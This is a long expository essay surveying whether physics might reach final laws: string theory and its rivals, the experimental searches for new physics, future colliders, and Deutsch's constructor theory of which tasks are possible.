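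A dimensionless number, such as the ratio of the electron's mass to the proton's, doesn't depend on the choice of units. The Standard Model contains about twenty such numbers, which physicists have to measure. String theory has the string length, but this only sets the unit for other lengths. When point particles interact, their paths meet at a point, and theorists can insert a number there for the strength of the interaction. Strings join smoothly, like two pipes merging into one, so there is no such point. The strength depends instead on the state of the strings.

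The obvious objection, which Dawid himself raises, is that the claim is circular. If string theory only approximates something deeper, its shortest length may be an approximation too. A theory's own equations are a poor guide to where it fails. As Crowther points out in *When do we stop digging?*, Newton's laws give sensible answers for any speed, and nothing in them indicates that they go wrong near the speed of light.

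Dawid concedes that the claim can't stand alone, but argues that independent reasons to think few other theories could fit the evidence strengthen it. If physicists have good grounds to believe that string theory has hardly any possible rivals, a deeper rival is also less likely. The strength of this reply depends on those grounds. He adds that covering everything, having no adjustable numbers and having a shortest length are unusual properties, which one might expect to find together in a final theory.

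String theory is also unfinished. It still had no complete formulation when Dawid wrote, 50 years after its first formula appeared and 44 years after theorists proposed it as a theory of all forces. String theorists thought they were close to completing it in the mid-1980s and again in the late 1990s, but were disappointed both times.

Dawid suspects that string theory's lack of adjustable numbers is part of the trouble. In most quantum theories, physicists begin with a case in which interactions are weak and quantum effects are small, then add corrections step by step. They can choose that case by setting a number in the theory to a small value. String theory has no such number, so its equations have to determine how strong the interactions are, and physicists would need to solve those equations before they knew which approximation to use. They have found equivalences that turn a very strong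 interaction of strength g into a weak one of strength 1/g, but these don't show what value g has in the full theory.

He considers three possible explanations of the incompleteness:

- **No complete equations exist, even in principle.** String theory would be a framework that holds together many low-energy descriptions, and nothing would determine how likely each of them is. This goes further than arguments from Gödel's theorem, which assume complete laws and ask what can be proved from them.
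- **The equations exist, but nobody can solve them.** Any calculation would be nearly as complicated as the universe itself. Dawid compares this to predicting where a leaf will land in an autumn wind.
- **A workable method exists, and physicists haven't found it yet.** This is what most of them hope. The past successes of physics support it, though string theory differs so much from earlier theories that they may be a poor guide.

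The physicists Lee Smolin and Sabine Hossenfelder and the mathematician Peter Woit favour the simpler explanation that the research programme has failed. Dawid answers that a final theory might take far longer to complete than any earlier one, so the old standards may not apply. If so, the theory is very hard to judge, because a correct final theory and a mistaken one could both remain unfinished for a century. If either of Dawid's first two explanations is right, physicists could have the final theory and still need to measure the constants of nature and use effective theories to work out what machines can do.

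### The landscape

Even a complete string theory might not explain why our world has the particles and forces it has. The six curled-up dimensions can take many shapes, and fields can thread through the holes in each shape in whole-number amounts. Every stable combination of shape and field amounts is a possible vacuum, a state of empty space with its own particles, forces and constants. If a shape had 500 places for a field to pass through, and the field could take ten values at each, there would be 10⁵⁰⁰ combinations. Theorists call the full set of vacua the landscape, and they often quote this figure for its size.

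String theory might have the rigid laws that Weinberg hoped for and still allow an enormous number of vacua, each describing a different possible world. Nobody can calculate which vacuum, if any, the theory favours. The only explanation for some constants could then be that we would not exist to observe them if their values were very different, an argument Weinberg himself applied to the energy of empty space in 1987. Some string theorists doubt that the proposed vacua resembling ours are real solutions of the theory, so the true number could be far smaller.

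The string theory landscape weakens the hope that the laws of physics allow only one possible world more than it weakens the claim that a theory is final, because the laws that allow many vacua could still be the deepest ones. The landscape also matters less to engineers than to Weinberg, because engineers need the constants of our own vacuum, which physicists can measure.

### Asymptotic safety

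Weinberg's other candidate ending was asymptotic safety, in which Newton's constant G shrinks as energy rises. A simple formula with this behaviour is

G(E) = G / (1 + E²/(g\*E_P²)),

where E_P is the Planck energy and g\* is a fixed number of roughly 1. At the energy of the Large Hadron Collider, G would change by only about one part in 10³⁰. Far above the Planck energy it would fall as 1/E², just fast enough for gravity's strength to settle at g\*.

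This would also solve the problem of gravity's infinitely many unknown constants. Most choices of those constants would make the interaction strengths grow to infinity at high energy. If only a small set of choices keeps them stable, physicists might need to measure just a few constants to determine all the others.

In an asymptotically safe theory, the strengths of the forces stop changing at short enough distances. From there on, physics looks the same at every magnification, like Pascal's worlds within worlds, so shorter distances bring no new laws. String theory would also rule out new laws at shorter distances, but by making those distances meaningless.

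The evidence is incomplete. The equations allow infinitely many terms, so theorists keep a limited number and check whether the result holds when they add more. It has so far, but it could still be a product of the approximation. In 2009 Mikhail Shaposhnikov and Christof Wetterich used the idea to predict a Higgs mass of about 126 GeV, within one per cent of the value CERN later measured. Their calculation assumed that no other new particles appear below the Planck scale.

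An asymptotically safe theory need not be final. Quantum chromodynamics isn't, even though Gross calls it a perfect quantum field theory, with no adjustable numbers apart from the quark masses. It can't explain, for example, why the strong force has its particular symmetry.

### Do consistency conditions single out strings?

Since 2024, several groups have studied more systematically whether string theory has rivals. They list the properties a sensible theory should have and look for everything that fits, a method known as the bootstrap. They work with scattering amplitudes, which are formulas for how likely colliding particles are to fly off in particular directions. String theory supplies two famous examples, the Veneziano amplitude for strings with loose ends and the Virasoro-Shapiro amplitude for closed loops, which include the carrier of gravity.

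*A Bootstrap Principle for the Spectrum and Scattering of Strings* (2024) presents the Veneziano amplitude as the only solution to one such problem. The theorists derived the particles' masses rather than assuming them. Two months later, in *Uniqueness Criteria for the Virasoro-Shapiro Amplitude*, Cheung, Hillman and Remmen (2024) used similar methods to derive the closed-string formula and a family of altered versions.

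Cheung, Remmen and colleagues (2025), in *Strings from Almost Nothing*, then cut the special assumptions to two. The first is ultrasoftness, which means that scattering falls off faster than any power of the energy when the exchanged momentum is fixed and large enough. The second is that certain parts of an amplitude vanish only at the values of exchanged momentum where consistency forces them to. Only the two string amplitudes met both conditions.

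The team acknowledges that amplitudes with extra zeros are not inconsistent, so its second assumption selects the simplest theory without ruling out the others. Ultrasoftness excludes ordinary quantum field theories from the start, so the result is not evidence against a field theory of gravity such as asymptotic safety. The calculation also leaves out the quantum corrections that a full theory would include. An earlier argument for uniqueness relied on a different assumption about zeros, which later work showed to be false in general.

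Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Infrared Consistency and the Uniqueness of String Amplitudes*, began with low energies. They assumed the greatest possible amount of supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between matter particles and force carriers that no experiment has detected. They added a condition on processes involving six particles and some assumptions about high energies. For forces other than gravity, only the Veneziano amplitude met these conditions. Huang used OpenAI's ChatGPT-6 Astra to help with the derivations.

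For gravity, there was an alternative to the string amplitude, in which particles of a single mass have an unlimited range of spins. The team could exclude it only by assuming that the lightest massive particles have finitely many spins. Given that assumption, if the smallest squared mass is s, the equations require another at 2s, which requires one at 3s, and so on, exactly the pattern of a vibrating string.

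The added assumption is reasonable because, as Cheung and colleagues note, infinitely many spins at one mass would describe an object of unlimited size. But the argument depends on a symmetry that experiments have not found at any energy tested so far. The bootstrap results make it harder to alter string theory while keeping its most attractive features, but they don't establish that nature has those features.

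### Support without experiments

Cheung and colleagues write that experiments will give no answer about string theory in the foreseeable future, "or perhaps ever". Dawid thinks physicists can have good reasons to trust it anyway. In his 2013 book *String Theory and the Scientific Method*, he pointed to the failure of long searches to find an alternative, the theory's success in explaining things it was not designed to explain, and the record of similar theories. Most particle physicists believed in the Higgs boson for decades before CERN found it, largely because nobody had a better idea.

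In Nature in 2014, the cosmologists George Ellis and Joseph Silk objected that some scientists had "explicitly set aside" the need for experiments when a theory was elegant enough, as Kumar reported in *The struggle for convergence* (2016). They used supersymmetry as a warning, because the Large Hadron Collider had not found the particles the theory predicts and they feared that its supporters would simply adjust their models to put those particles out of reach. Peebles, who does not argue against string theory in particular, gives a general reason for caution. People are very good at inventing theories to fit what they already know, which is why physicists put so much weight on predictions that nobody built into the theory.

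The two sides disagree mainly about what a failed search for alternatives proves. A failed search means little if few people have looked, or if they have all looked in the same place. The bootstrap improves on an ordinary search because it covers every amplitude that meets the stated conditions, including those nobody has thought of, but its conditions include assumptions that physicists don't know to be true. The Higgs example offers limited reassurance, since that particle appeared at about 10¹¹ eV and string theory concerns energies up to 10¹⁷ times higher. Arguments of Dawid's kind can justify working on string theory, but they are weak grounds for declaring a technology permanently impossible.

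### When could physicists stop looking?

In *When do we stop digging?*, Crowther asked why physicists don't regard their present theories as fundamental, and turned the reasons into nine conditions.

| Condition | What a fundamental theory needs | Where present theories fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Complete at high energy | Predictions at every energy | The quantum theory of electromagnetism breaks down at very short distances |
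| Non-perturbative | Exact solutions | Most quantum field theories rely on approximations |
| Natural | No extreme sensitivity to high-energy details | The Higgs mass appears finely adjusted |
| Unified | A common origin for all forces | The Standard Model joins separate fields |
| Single | One theory for everything | Gravity has a theory of its own |
| Internally consistent | No harmful infinities | General relativity fails inside black holes |
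| Comprehensive | One description of everything at the deepest level, with no gaps or overlaps | General relativity and quantum theory both apply at the Planck scale, and conflict |
| Background independent | No structures put in by hand | Quantum field theories assume a fixed spacetime |
| Definite | An account of why measurements have definite results | Quantum mechanics gives no agreed account |

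String theory appears to do well at unifying physics and describing high energies. But in its present form, it relies on approximations and describes strings moving through a spacetime that theorists have to supply. It also keeps quantum mechanics unchanged, including the measurement problem.

Crowther admits that some of the conditions are hard to defend, since nature need not be unified or suit our mathematics. She thinks physicists may assume that a theory meeting all nine conditions is fundamental unless they find evidence against it. To be certain, they would need measurements at every possible energy.

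## How much new physics do experiments leave room for?

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) tests energies up to about 10¹³ eV, and physicists there have found no new elementary particle since the Higgs boson in 2012. But astronomers see effects that no known particle or force explains, so there must be some new physics, meaning particles, forces or laws outside the Standard Model and general relativity. Nobody knows how much there is or whether experiments can reach it.

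### Three kinds of open question

The firmest evidence for new physics comes from observations that the known laws don't cover, or may not cover.

| Phenomenon | What observers see | What the known laws lack | Energy or mass where the explanation might lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark matter | Galaxies pull on stars and light as if they held about five times more matter than astronomers can account for | A particle or other object that supplies the pull | From about 10⁻²² eV to beyond the Planck scale |
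| Neutrino masses | Neutrinos change type in flight, which requires mass | A source for the masses, since the original Standard Model has none | Perhaps near 10²⁵ eV, perhaps far lower |
| Excess of matter | The early universe had about one extra particle of matter per billion pairs of matter and antimatter | A process that favours matter strongly enough | Often placed between 10¹¹ and 10²⁵ eV |
| Dark energy | The expansion of the universe is speeding up | Possibly nothing, if dark energy is constant | About 10⁻³ eV |

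Dark energy may or may not require new physics. Einstein's equations allow empty space to have a constant energy, so if dark energy never changes, physicists can describe it without a new law. Only its size would be strange, because a rough estimate with a cutoff at the Planck scale is about 10^120 times too large. If dark energy changes over time, something new must be changing it.

Conflicts between theories are another reason to expect new laws. General relativity and quantum theory, for example, conflict at the Planck scale, but that scale is so far beyond the reach of existing experiments that experimenters can't use the conflict to decide where to look.

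The weakest evidence comes from numbers that look unnatural. They don't contradict the known laws, but physicists suspect that they have a cause. The best-known example is the mass of the Higgs boson.

### The hierarchy problem

The Higgs boson's mass is about 10¹⁷ times smaller than the Planck energy. Quantum theory makes this look like an extraordinary coincidence, because short-lived "virtual" particles around the Higgs boson change its mass. If the Standard Model holds up to a cutoff Λ, then roughly

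m_H² ≈ m₀² + cΛ²,

where m_H is the measured mass, m₀ is the mass the theory starts with, and c is a number of about 0.04 in size that comes mostly from the top quark. For Λ = 10¹² eV, the last term is about 4 × 10²² eV², close to the measured m_H² of 1.6 × 10²² eV². For Λ at the Planck scale, it is about 6 × 10⁵⁴ eV², which is why the cancellation has to run to more than thirty digits.

In January 2026, Wolchover's *Is Particle Physics Dead, Dying, or Just Hard?* recalled the theorist Edward Witten's 1981 idea that extra particles only slightly heavier than the Higgs boson would offset the known particles' effects on its mass. In supersymmetry, each known particle has a partner whose effect on the Higgs mass has the opposite sign, so the two effects nearly cancel if the partner is not too heavy. The LHC should have had enough energy to make such partners.

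This reasoning assumes that large accidental cancellations are unlikely. Experiments can measure only the sum of m₀² and cΛ², which can match the observed value however large the two terms are. Similar reasoning has a mixed record. Mary Gaillard and Benjamin Lee used it in 1974 to estimate the mass of the charm quark shortly before its discovery. The same reasoning applied to dark energy suggests new physics at about 10⁻³ eV, but physicists have looked there and found none.

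### Searches at the Large Hadron Collider

Physicists at the LHC look for heavy particles mainly in two ways. A particle that decays immediately into visible particles produces a bump in the data at its own mass. A particle that escapes undetected carries away momentum, leaving the momentum of the visible particles unbalanced. Neither method has revealed an elementary particle beyond the Standard Model. In the simplest supersymmetric models, the partner of the gluon must now be heavier than about 2.3 × 10¹² eV. A heavier copy of the Z boson, with the same interactions, would have to be heavier than about 5 × 10¹² eV.

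Both figures are well below the LHC's collision energy, because protons are made of quarks and gluons, each carrying only part of the proton's energy. The limits also depend on the model. A gluon partner could be lighter and still undetected if its decay released little visible energy.

These results make Witten's solution less attractive but don't rule it out. If Λ is 10¹³ eV, the formula above requires a cancellation to about one part in 250, which is odd but a much smaller coincidence than a cancellation to thirty digits.

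Physicists also measure how often known processes occur, since an undiscovered particle could shift the rates slightly. AI pattern recognition has made collision sorting more accurate, and Wolchover reports that the rates have matched the Standard Model better as the measurements have improved. The LHC is due to run until 2041, according to CERN. Its collision energy will hardly increase, so the remaining years will mainly help physicists find rare processes and small deviations.

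### The muon's magnetism

For two decades, one of the most promising signs of new physics came from the muon, a particle like the electron but about 200 times heavier. A muon acts as a tiny magnet, and its strength is proportional to a number called g. Without virtual particles, g would be exactly 2. Physicists therefore measure the anomaly

a = (g − 2)/2,

to which every kind of particle in nature contributes, including undiscovered ones. Aguillard, Albahri and colleagues (2026), in *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment*, explain that in most models a new particle of mass M contributes in proportion to m²/M², where m is the mass of the particle under test. This makes the muon about 43,000 times more sensitive than the electron.

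At Fermilab, a particle physics laboratory near Chicago, the team sent muons with aligned spins around a magnetic ring. If g were exactly 2, each spin would turn at the same rate as the muon's direction of travel. The spins actually make about 229,000 extra turns a second. Muons decay into positrons, the antiparticles of electrons, and the number of high-energy positrons rises and falls as the spins turn. To calculate a, the team compared this rhythm with the rate at which protons in a water sample turn in the same magnetic field.

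The first Fermilab result, in *Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment to 0.46 ppm* (2021), was 3.3 standard deviations above the prediction. A standard deviation is the typical size of a random error, and chance alone produces a gap of three or more only a few times in a thousand. Physicists usually require five standard deviations before announcing a discovery.

The measured value has barely changed since then, but the predicted value has. The hardest part to calculate is the effect of virtual quarks and gluons. Theorists used to derive it from experiments in which electrons and positrons collide and turn into particles made of quarks. Then CMD-3, an experiment in Novosibirsk, produced a result that conflicted with the earlier ones. In *The anomalous magnetic moment of the muon in the Standard Model*, Aliberti, Aoyama and colleagues (2025) judged the results too inconsistent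 to combine. They instead used computer calculations that apply the equations of the strong force to a grid of points in space and time, and this raised the prediction considerably.

Combined measurements now give the muon's anomalous magnetic moment as 116,592,071.5 ± 14.5, in units of 10⁻¹¹, and the Standard Model prediction is 116,592,033 ± 62. The difference, 38 ± 63, is consistent with zero. But the prediction's uncertainty is over four times the measurement's, and nobody has explained why the collision experiments disagree with one another.

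The agreement also leaves plenty of room for heavy particles. For a particle with a mass of 10¹² eV, m²/M² is about 10⁻⁸. The particle's predicted effect on a is usually this ratio times a factor for the strength of the interaction. If that factor is 1/100, the particle changes a by about 10⁻¹⁰, which is only a sixth of the uncertainty in the prediction.

### A fourth neutrino

In the 1990s, physicists running the LSND experiment at Los Alamos saw too many electron antineutrinos in a beam of muon antineutrinos. The three known types of neutrino change into one another too slowly to explain the excess over such a short distance. A fourth type could explain it. Physicists call it a sterile neutrino, because it would feel none of the Standard Model's forces. In a simple version, the chance of a change is

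P = sin²(2θ) × sin²(1.27 Δm² L/E),

where θ measures how strongly the types mix, Δm² is the difference between their squared masses in eV², L is the distance in kilometres and E is the energy in units of 10⁹ eV.

In MiniBooNE, a later experiment at Fermilab, L and E were both about ten times larger. *Search for an Anomalous Excess of Single Photons* (2025) explains that this kept L/E the same while greatly changing the likely sources of error. MiniBooNE also found an excess, but its detector could not reliably tell electrons from photons.

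MicroBooNE, a successor filled with liquid argon, recorded particle tracks in more detail and received neutrinos from two beams with different proportions of electron neutrinos. In a single beam, new electron neutrinos could replace others that had disappeared, hiding both effects, but this could not happen equally in both beams. *Search for Light Sterile Neutrinos With Two Neutrino Beams at MicroBooNE* (2025) excludes, at 95 per cent confidence, a single light sterile neutrino as the explanation for the LSND and MiniBooNE results. In December 2025, KATRIN, a German experiment that measures electrons from decaying tritium, also reported no sign of a light sterile neutrino.

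The original excesses still have no agreed explanation. The MicroBooNE team mentions several possibilities, including more than one kind of light sterile neutrino, neutrinos that decay, and other unknown particles. Two more detectors at Fermilab will help to test these ideas. None of these searches excludes very heavy sterile neutrinos, which many theorists favour as the explanation for the known neutrinos' small masses.

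Neutrinos might also explain the excess of matter if they and their antiparticles behave differently. Fermilab's *Construction begins on massive underground neutrino experiment* (2026) describes workers nearly a mile under South Dakota assembling the frames of detectors that will look for such a difference. Finding one would support the idea but wouldn't prove that neutrinos produced the excess, because the excess arose at energies no experiment has reproduced.

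### Dark matter

Many physicists expected dark matter to consist of particles with masses of roughly 10¹⁰ to 10¹³ eV that occasionally collide with ordinary atoms. The LUX-ZEPLIN experiment, deep underground in South Dakota, searches for these collisions in seven tonnes of liquid xenon. Each collision would produce a flash of light and knock a few electrons loose. By 2024, the experiment had found no collisions attributable to dark matter. This result implies that a proton or neutron presents an effective target area of at most about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ square centimetres to a dark matter particle with a mass of 4 × 10¹⁰ eV. That is about 10²² times smaller than a proton's actual cross-section.

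Results from larger detectors of this kind will be harder to interpret, because neutrinos from the Sun produce signals similar to those expected from dark matter. The LUX-ZEPLIN team reported evidence of these neutrinos in December 2025.

Xenon detectors searching for dark matter have excluded many promising candidates but only a small part of the range of possibilities. Axions, for example, could be so light that they behave like waves, and physicists look for them with different equipment. Dark matter might also interact only through gravity, and then no xenon detector would find it. Astronomers would still see its pull on galaxies, so even a long series of failed searches can't show that dark matter doesn't exist.

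### Is dark energy changing?

The most striking recent evidence for new physics concerns dark energy. The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), on a telescope in Arizona, maps galaxies in three dimensions. Sound waves in the early universe left galaxies slightly more likely to be a certain distance apart, now about 490 million light-years. Astronomers measure how large this distance appears at different times in the past to work out how fast the universe expanded.

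They describe dark energy by w, its pressure divided by its energy density, and usually allow it to change according to

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − s),

where s is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0.

In March 2025, the DESI team published results from nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars (very bright galaxy cores). *DESI DR2 Results II* (Abdul Karim, Aguilar and colleagues, 2025) reports that dark energy that changes over time fits the galaxy map and the afterglow of the big bang better than constant dark energy, by 3.1 standard deviations. With data from supernovae, or exploding stars, added, the preference was between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the supernova catalogue. In the best fits, dark energy has weakened in recent times.

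That spread is a reason for caution. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) points out that the signal came from combining datasets, so an error in one of them could create or exaggerate it. In late 2025, astronomers recalibrated the supernova catalogue behind the highest figure, which fell from 4.2 to 3.2.

The idea that dark energy changes over time has mostly held up against evidence from later in 2026. In September, Lea (2026) reported in *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* that a catalogue of almost 3,000 supernovae favours this idea. In November, according to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of the separate Dark Energy Survey did not quite fit the standard theory either. In *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026), Catherine Heymans, Scotland's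 Astronomer Royal, said she was "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

These results are not fully independent, because different teams often use some of the same supernovae. The expansion of the universe can also keep speeding up while dark energy weakens. In June, Lea (2026), in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*, reported astronomers' relief that it is still doing so. If dark energy really is weakening, physicists will need a new ingredient, perhaps an extremely light field. The weakening would affect how many galaxies a civilisation could ever reach, but higher-energy colliders would probably be the wrong tool for studying it.

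### What a null result covers

The LHC can directly produce new particles with masses up to several times 10¹² eV, depending on the particle. The Planck scale is more than fifteen powers of ten higher. Before 2012, the hierarchy problem gave physicists a reason to expect new particles near the bottom of the range between the two. Without that reason, they have no good grounds for expecting new particles in one part of the range rather than another.

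Precise measurements reach higher, but the cost in precision is steep. Because the effect of new physics at energy Λ shrinks as (E/Λ)², a measurement at energy E with fractional error δ can detect it up to about

Λ ≈ E/√δ.

A measurement made at 10¹¹ eV with an accuracy of one part in 10,000 is sensitive to new physics at energies up to 10¹³ eV. Probing energies ten times higher requires a hundred times the precision, and reaching the Planck scale would require an accuracy of about one part in 10³⁴.

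Proton decay, which Weinberg expected someone to see eventually, is an exception, because even one clear example would be a discovery. Physicists watching a huge tank of water in Japan have found none, which implies an average lifetime above 10³⁴ years for the most closely studied kinds of decay. In many unified theories, the lifetime grows as the fourth power of the mass of the particle that causes the decay, so this limit tests masses of about 10²⁵ eV, though only in theories that allow protons to decay.

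Physicists have good evidence that there are few undiscovered particles that are light enough for the LHC to produce and that interact strongly enough for it to detect. They have no comparable evidence about heavier particles or ones that interact more weakly, so many of those may remain undiscovered.

### Dead, dying or hard

The physicists Wolchover interviewed mostly accept the same experimental results, but they disagree about whether further searches are likely to find new physics. Adam Falkowski, a theorist in Paris, predicted in 2012 that the field would slowly decay without a way to find heavier particles, and he now thinks experimental particle physics is dying. He worries about the cost and duration of future colliders, and sees "no hints that something is there within the reach of the next collider". He has moved to studying the mathematical structure of scattering amplitudes,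 which he hopes will extend to quantum gravity.

Matt Strassler, affiliated with Harvard, thinks too many of his colleagues assumed new physics must be heavy. Light particles could still be hidden in the LHC's existing data, for example if an unstable kind of dark matter occasionally decayed into extra pairs of muons. He is also enthusiastic about thorium-229, whose radioactive decay might reveal changes in the constants of nature. Strassler's searches could succeed even if Falkowski is right about the next collider.

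Michelangelo Mangano of CERN thinks the LHC is worth running even if it finds no new particles, because many consequences of the Standard Model are hard to calculate and physicists can learn them by experiment. This is a good reason to keep running the LHC, but a weaker reason to build a much more expensive machine.

Cari Cesarotti, a young theorist at CERN, argues that pessimism is self-fulfilling, because students hear that the field is dead and leave, so fewer people work on the hierarchy problem. Both she and Schott (2026) call the subject hard. In *Particle Physics Is Not Over*, Schott wants physicists to combine colliders with gravitational-wave astronomy, cosmology and quantum technology. More people and better methods would improve the chances of finding any new physics within reach, but nobody knows whether there is any. Wolchover ends with the possibility that physicists already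 have every experimental clue they will ever get.

### The next colliders

CERN's preferred successor to the LHC is the Future Circular Collider, which would occupy a new 91-kilometre tunnel under France and Switzerland. It would first collide electrons with positrons at up to 3.65 × 10¹¹ eV. That is far below the LHC's energy, but these particles have no parts, so their collisions are cleaner. heise online's *CERN Council Decides on Strategy Update* (2026) reports an expected yield of almost three million Higgs bosons over 15 years.

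The *Future Circular Collider Feasibility Study Report* (2025) puts the construction cost of this first stage at 14.0 billion Swiss francs, or 15.3 billion with four experiments. Neither figure includes staff costs or the further 1.26 billion francs needed to reach the highest energies.

On 22 May 2026, CERN's council unanimously named the machine its preferred next flagship, but it has not approved construction. It hopes to decide by 2028, and the collider could start in the mid-to-late 2040s. In *Regrouping for success*, council president Fountas (2026) writes that a smaller version is the fallback. He lists €3 billion in the European Union's draft budget and €860 million in private pledges, which together would cover about a quarter of the cost. In October, WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) still described difficult funding negotiations ahead.

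CERN has made sacrifices for a collider before, shedding roughly 800 permanent staff while it built the LHC (Canelli 2026, *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*). Physicists could then promise governments that the LHC would find either the Higgs boson or something else in its place. They can't make such a promise for its successor, because the Standard Model now gives sensible answers at energies far beyond the reach of any planned machine.

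Many American physicists want a muon collider. Electrons lose energy as radiation when they travel in a circle, and muons of the same energy lose about two billion times less because they are heavier. Muons also have no known parts, so all of their energy goes into the collision. In *Muon Collider*, Palmer, Schulte and Shiltsev (2026) estimate that muons colliding at 10¹³ eV or slightly more would match protons at about 10¹⁴ eV in producing some heavy particles. Such a machine could test two simple dark matter candidates, with masses near 1.1 × 10¹² and 2.7 × 10¹² eV.

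Muons are difficult to collide because a muon at rest lasts only 2.2 millionths of a second. At 5 × 10¹² eV, relativity stretches this to about a tenth of a second, enough for a few thousand laps of a small ring. Before the muons enter the ring, engineers must gather them from a diffuse cloud, squeeze them into a narrow beam and accelerate them. Palmer and colleagues know of no fundamental barrier, but *The muon collider* (2026) reports that the squeezing still needs a full demonstration, which the collider's supporters plan for the 2030s. A first collider might operate around mid-century. *Modelling electroweak interactions at lepton colliders* (2026) estimates that a 10¹³ eV machine on a new site would cost 14 to 28 billion francs, most likely 19 billion.

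Late this century, CERN could use a 91-kilometre tunnel for a proton collider with about seven times the LHC's energy. The LHC's energy is fifteen powers of ten below the Planck scale, and the new collider would extend the search by less than one of them.

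## Would complete laws settle what can be built?

Even if physicists found every law of nature, they might still not know how to build the machines that those laws allow. The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks this ignorance would be the only remaining obstacle. His 2011 book *The beginning of infinity* argues that people can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature don't forbid, once they have the right knowledge.

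If Deutsch is right that every regularity in nature has an explanation, complete laws would determine which technologies are possible. Suppose no law ruled out a transformation, but people could never bring it about, whatever they learned. Their permanent failure would be a regularity, and its explanation would be a law of nature or a consequence of one. The laws would therefore forbid the transformation, which contradicts the supposition.

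### Possible and impossible tasks

Physicists usually write a law as an equation for calculating later states of the world from its state at one moment. Deutsch (2012), in *Constructor Theory*, proposes to state laws in terms of tasks instead. A task specifies some starting states and the results that should follow from them. A constructor is anything that brings about the change and can then do it again, such as a catalyst, a heat engine or, roughly, a factory. A task is possible if the laws set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it or how well the constructor could keep its ability to do so. Otherwise the task is impossible, and *Constructor theory of time* (2025) allows "no third option between possible and impossible".

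Chemistry already has laws of this kind. Three molecules of hydrogen and one of nitrogen contain only enough atoms for two molecules of ammonia, so a chemist can know, without examining any catalysts, that none can make three from them.

Deutsch uses perpetual motion to explain why such laws are valuable. Suppose an inventor's perpetual motion machine fails because an axle exerts too little torque on a wheel. The inventor will change the axle and try again unless they know that no machine can create energy.

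The usual law of energy conservation doesn't by itself rule out perpetual motion machines. When two systems interact, one gains the energy that the other loses. If the second system's energy could fall without limit, it could drive the first one forever. Physicists therefore also need the fact that energy has a lower limit. Deutsch replaces both facts with a single statement, that a task is impossible if it would change the total energy of the things it acts on.

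A possible task also differs from an event that the equations of motion permit, a distinction central to *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016). Those equations work equally well backwards in time, so they allow the heat in a car's brakes to turn back into motion and push the car forward. That is extremely unlikely, and no machine could make it happen reliably. In constructor theory, turning work entirely into heat can be possible while the reverse is impossible. Engineers need this stricter sense of "possible" because they want machines that work repeatedly.

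Deutsch presents his principles as guesses. One of them, the composition principle, is that any properly connected network of possible tasks is itself a possible task. If it is true, engineers who know that each step of a process is possible can conclude that the whole process is possible.

Deutsch nonetheless doesn't expect a final theory. In a passage reprinted in The Marginalian (2011), he asks whether progress must end in catastrophe or "in some sort of completion", and answers that it is unbounded. When Horgan asked Deutsch about his utopia in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he replied, "We shall always be at the beginning of infinity." Deutsch regards scientific theories as guesses that people keep improving, and he wrote in 2012 that no theory can explain everything it refers to. Each new explanation therefore leaves something more to explain.

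This is consistent with the dichotomy, which is about the true laws, whether or not anyone ever knows them all. Endless progress is also consistent with fixed limits. For example, people could keep inventing new things forever even if none of them could ever travel faster than light.

### Resources, starting conditions and search

A shortage of resources can't refute the dichotomy, because Deutsch includes resources in the task. The description of a task must specify its inputs, including its source of energy, and the waste it may produce. A machine that stops when its battery runs down has not performed the task of running forever, but it may be able to perform a different task whose inputs include a supply of charged batteries. That task is possible even though people without batteries can't perform it.

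Deutsch's definition therefore describes what the laws allow, not what a civilisation has the resources to build. It requires that a constructor could be made arbitrarily accurate and durable, but a civilisation with finite matter and energy could presumably improve its machines only so far. Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is more relevant to what could be built in practice, because it accounts for material constraints.

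Starting conditions are a harder problem for Deutsch. A universe could have our laws but so little matter, spread so thinly, that no stars formed. Its laws would allow the same tasks, but nobody would exist to perform them. In the usual view of physics, what happens depends on both the laws and the initial state, so complete laws alone don't determine what anyone can build.

Deutsch replies that the initial state is not fundamental. He expects it to follow from laws about which tasks are possible. If the laws require, for example, that someone could build a general-purpose computer billions of years after the beginning, they rule out many initial states. But he offers this as a hope and has not derived our universe's initial state from such laws. Until someone does, permanent failure might result from how the universe happened to begin, which would leave a gap in the argument for the dichotomy.

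Deutsch's claim and Bostrom's differ most over knowledge. Suppose a safe opens only with the right 300-digit number. Anyone who knows the number can open it in minutes, so opening it is a possible task. But if each of the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe had tried a billion billion numbers a second since the big bang, they would have tried only about 10¹¹⁶ of the 10³⁰⁰ possibilities. Deutsch's dichotomy still holds because it covers only people who have the right knowledge, whereas Bostrom conjectures that people will find it.

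One safe is not an important basic capability, so it doesn't refute the conjecture. A counterexample would have to be an important technology of the kind Bostrom describes, whose designers have no partial successes to guide them. Even an extremely complex machine need not be like this, since evolution produced brains through a long series of simpler forms that also worked. Nobody has identified an important technology that is like the safe, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because one would be very hard to notice. The conjecture is a claim about how research goes, so no list of physical laws implies it.

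### Showing that something is possible

Eric Drexler, whose method Bostrom recommends, uses the term "exploratory engineering" for the study of machines that nobody can yet build. The engineer chooses a design simple enough to analyse with known laws, leaves wide margins for error, and asks whether it would work, which is a separate question from how to manufacture it.

One of Drexler's examples is the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who published a theory of space rockets in 1903. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed v, and the rocket's mass falls from m₀ to m₁ as it burns its fuel, the rocket gains a speed of

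Δv = v × ln(m₀/m₁).

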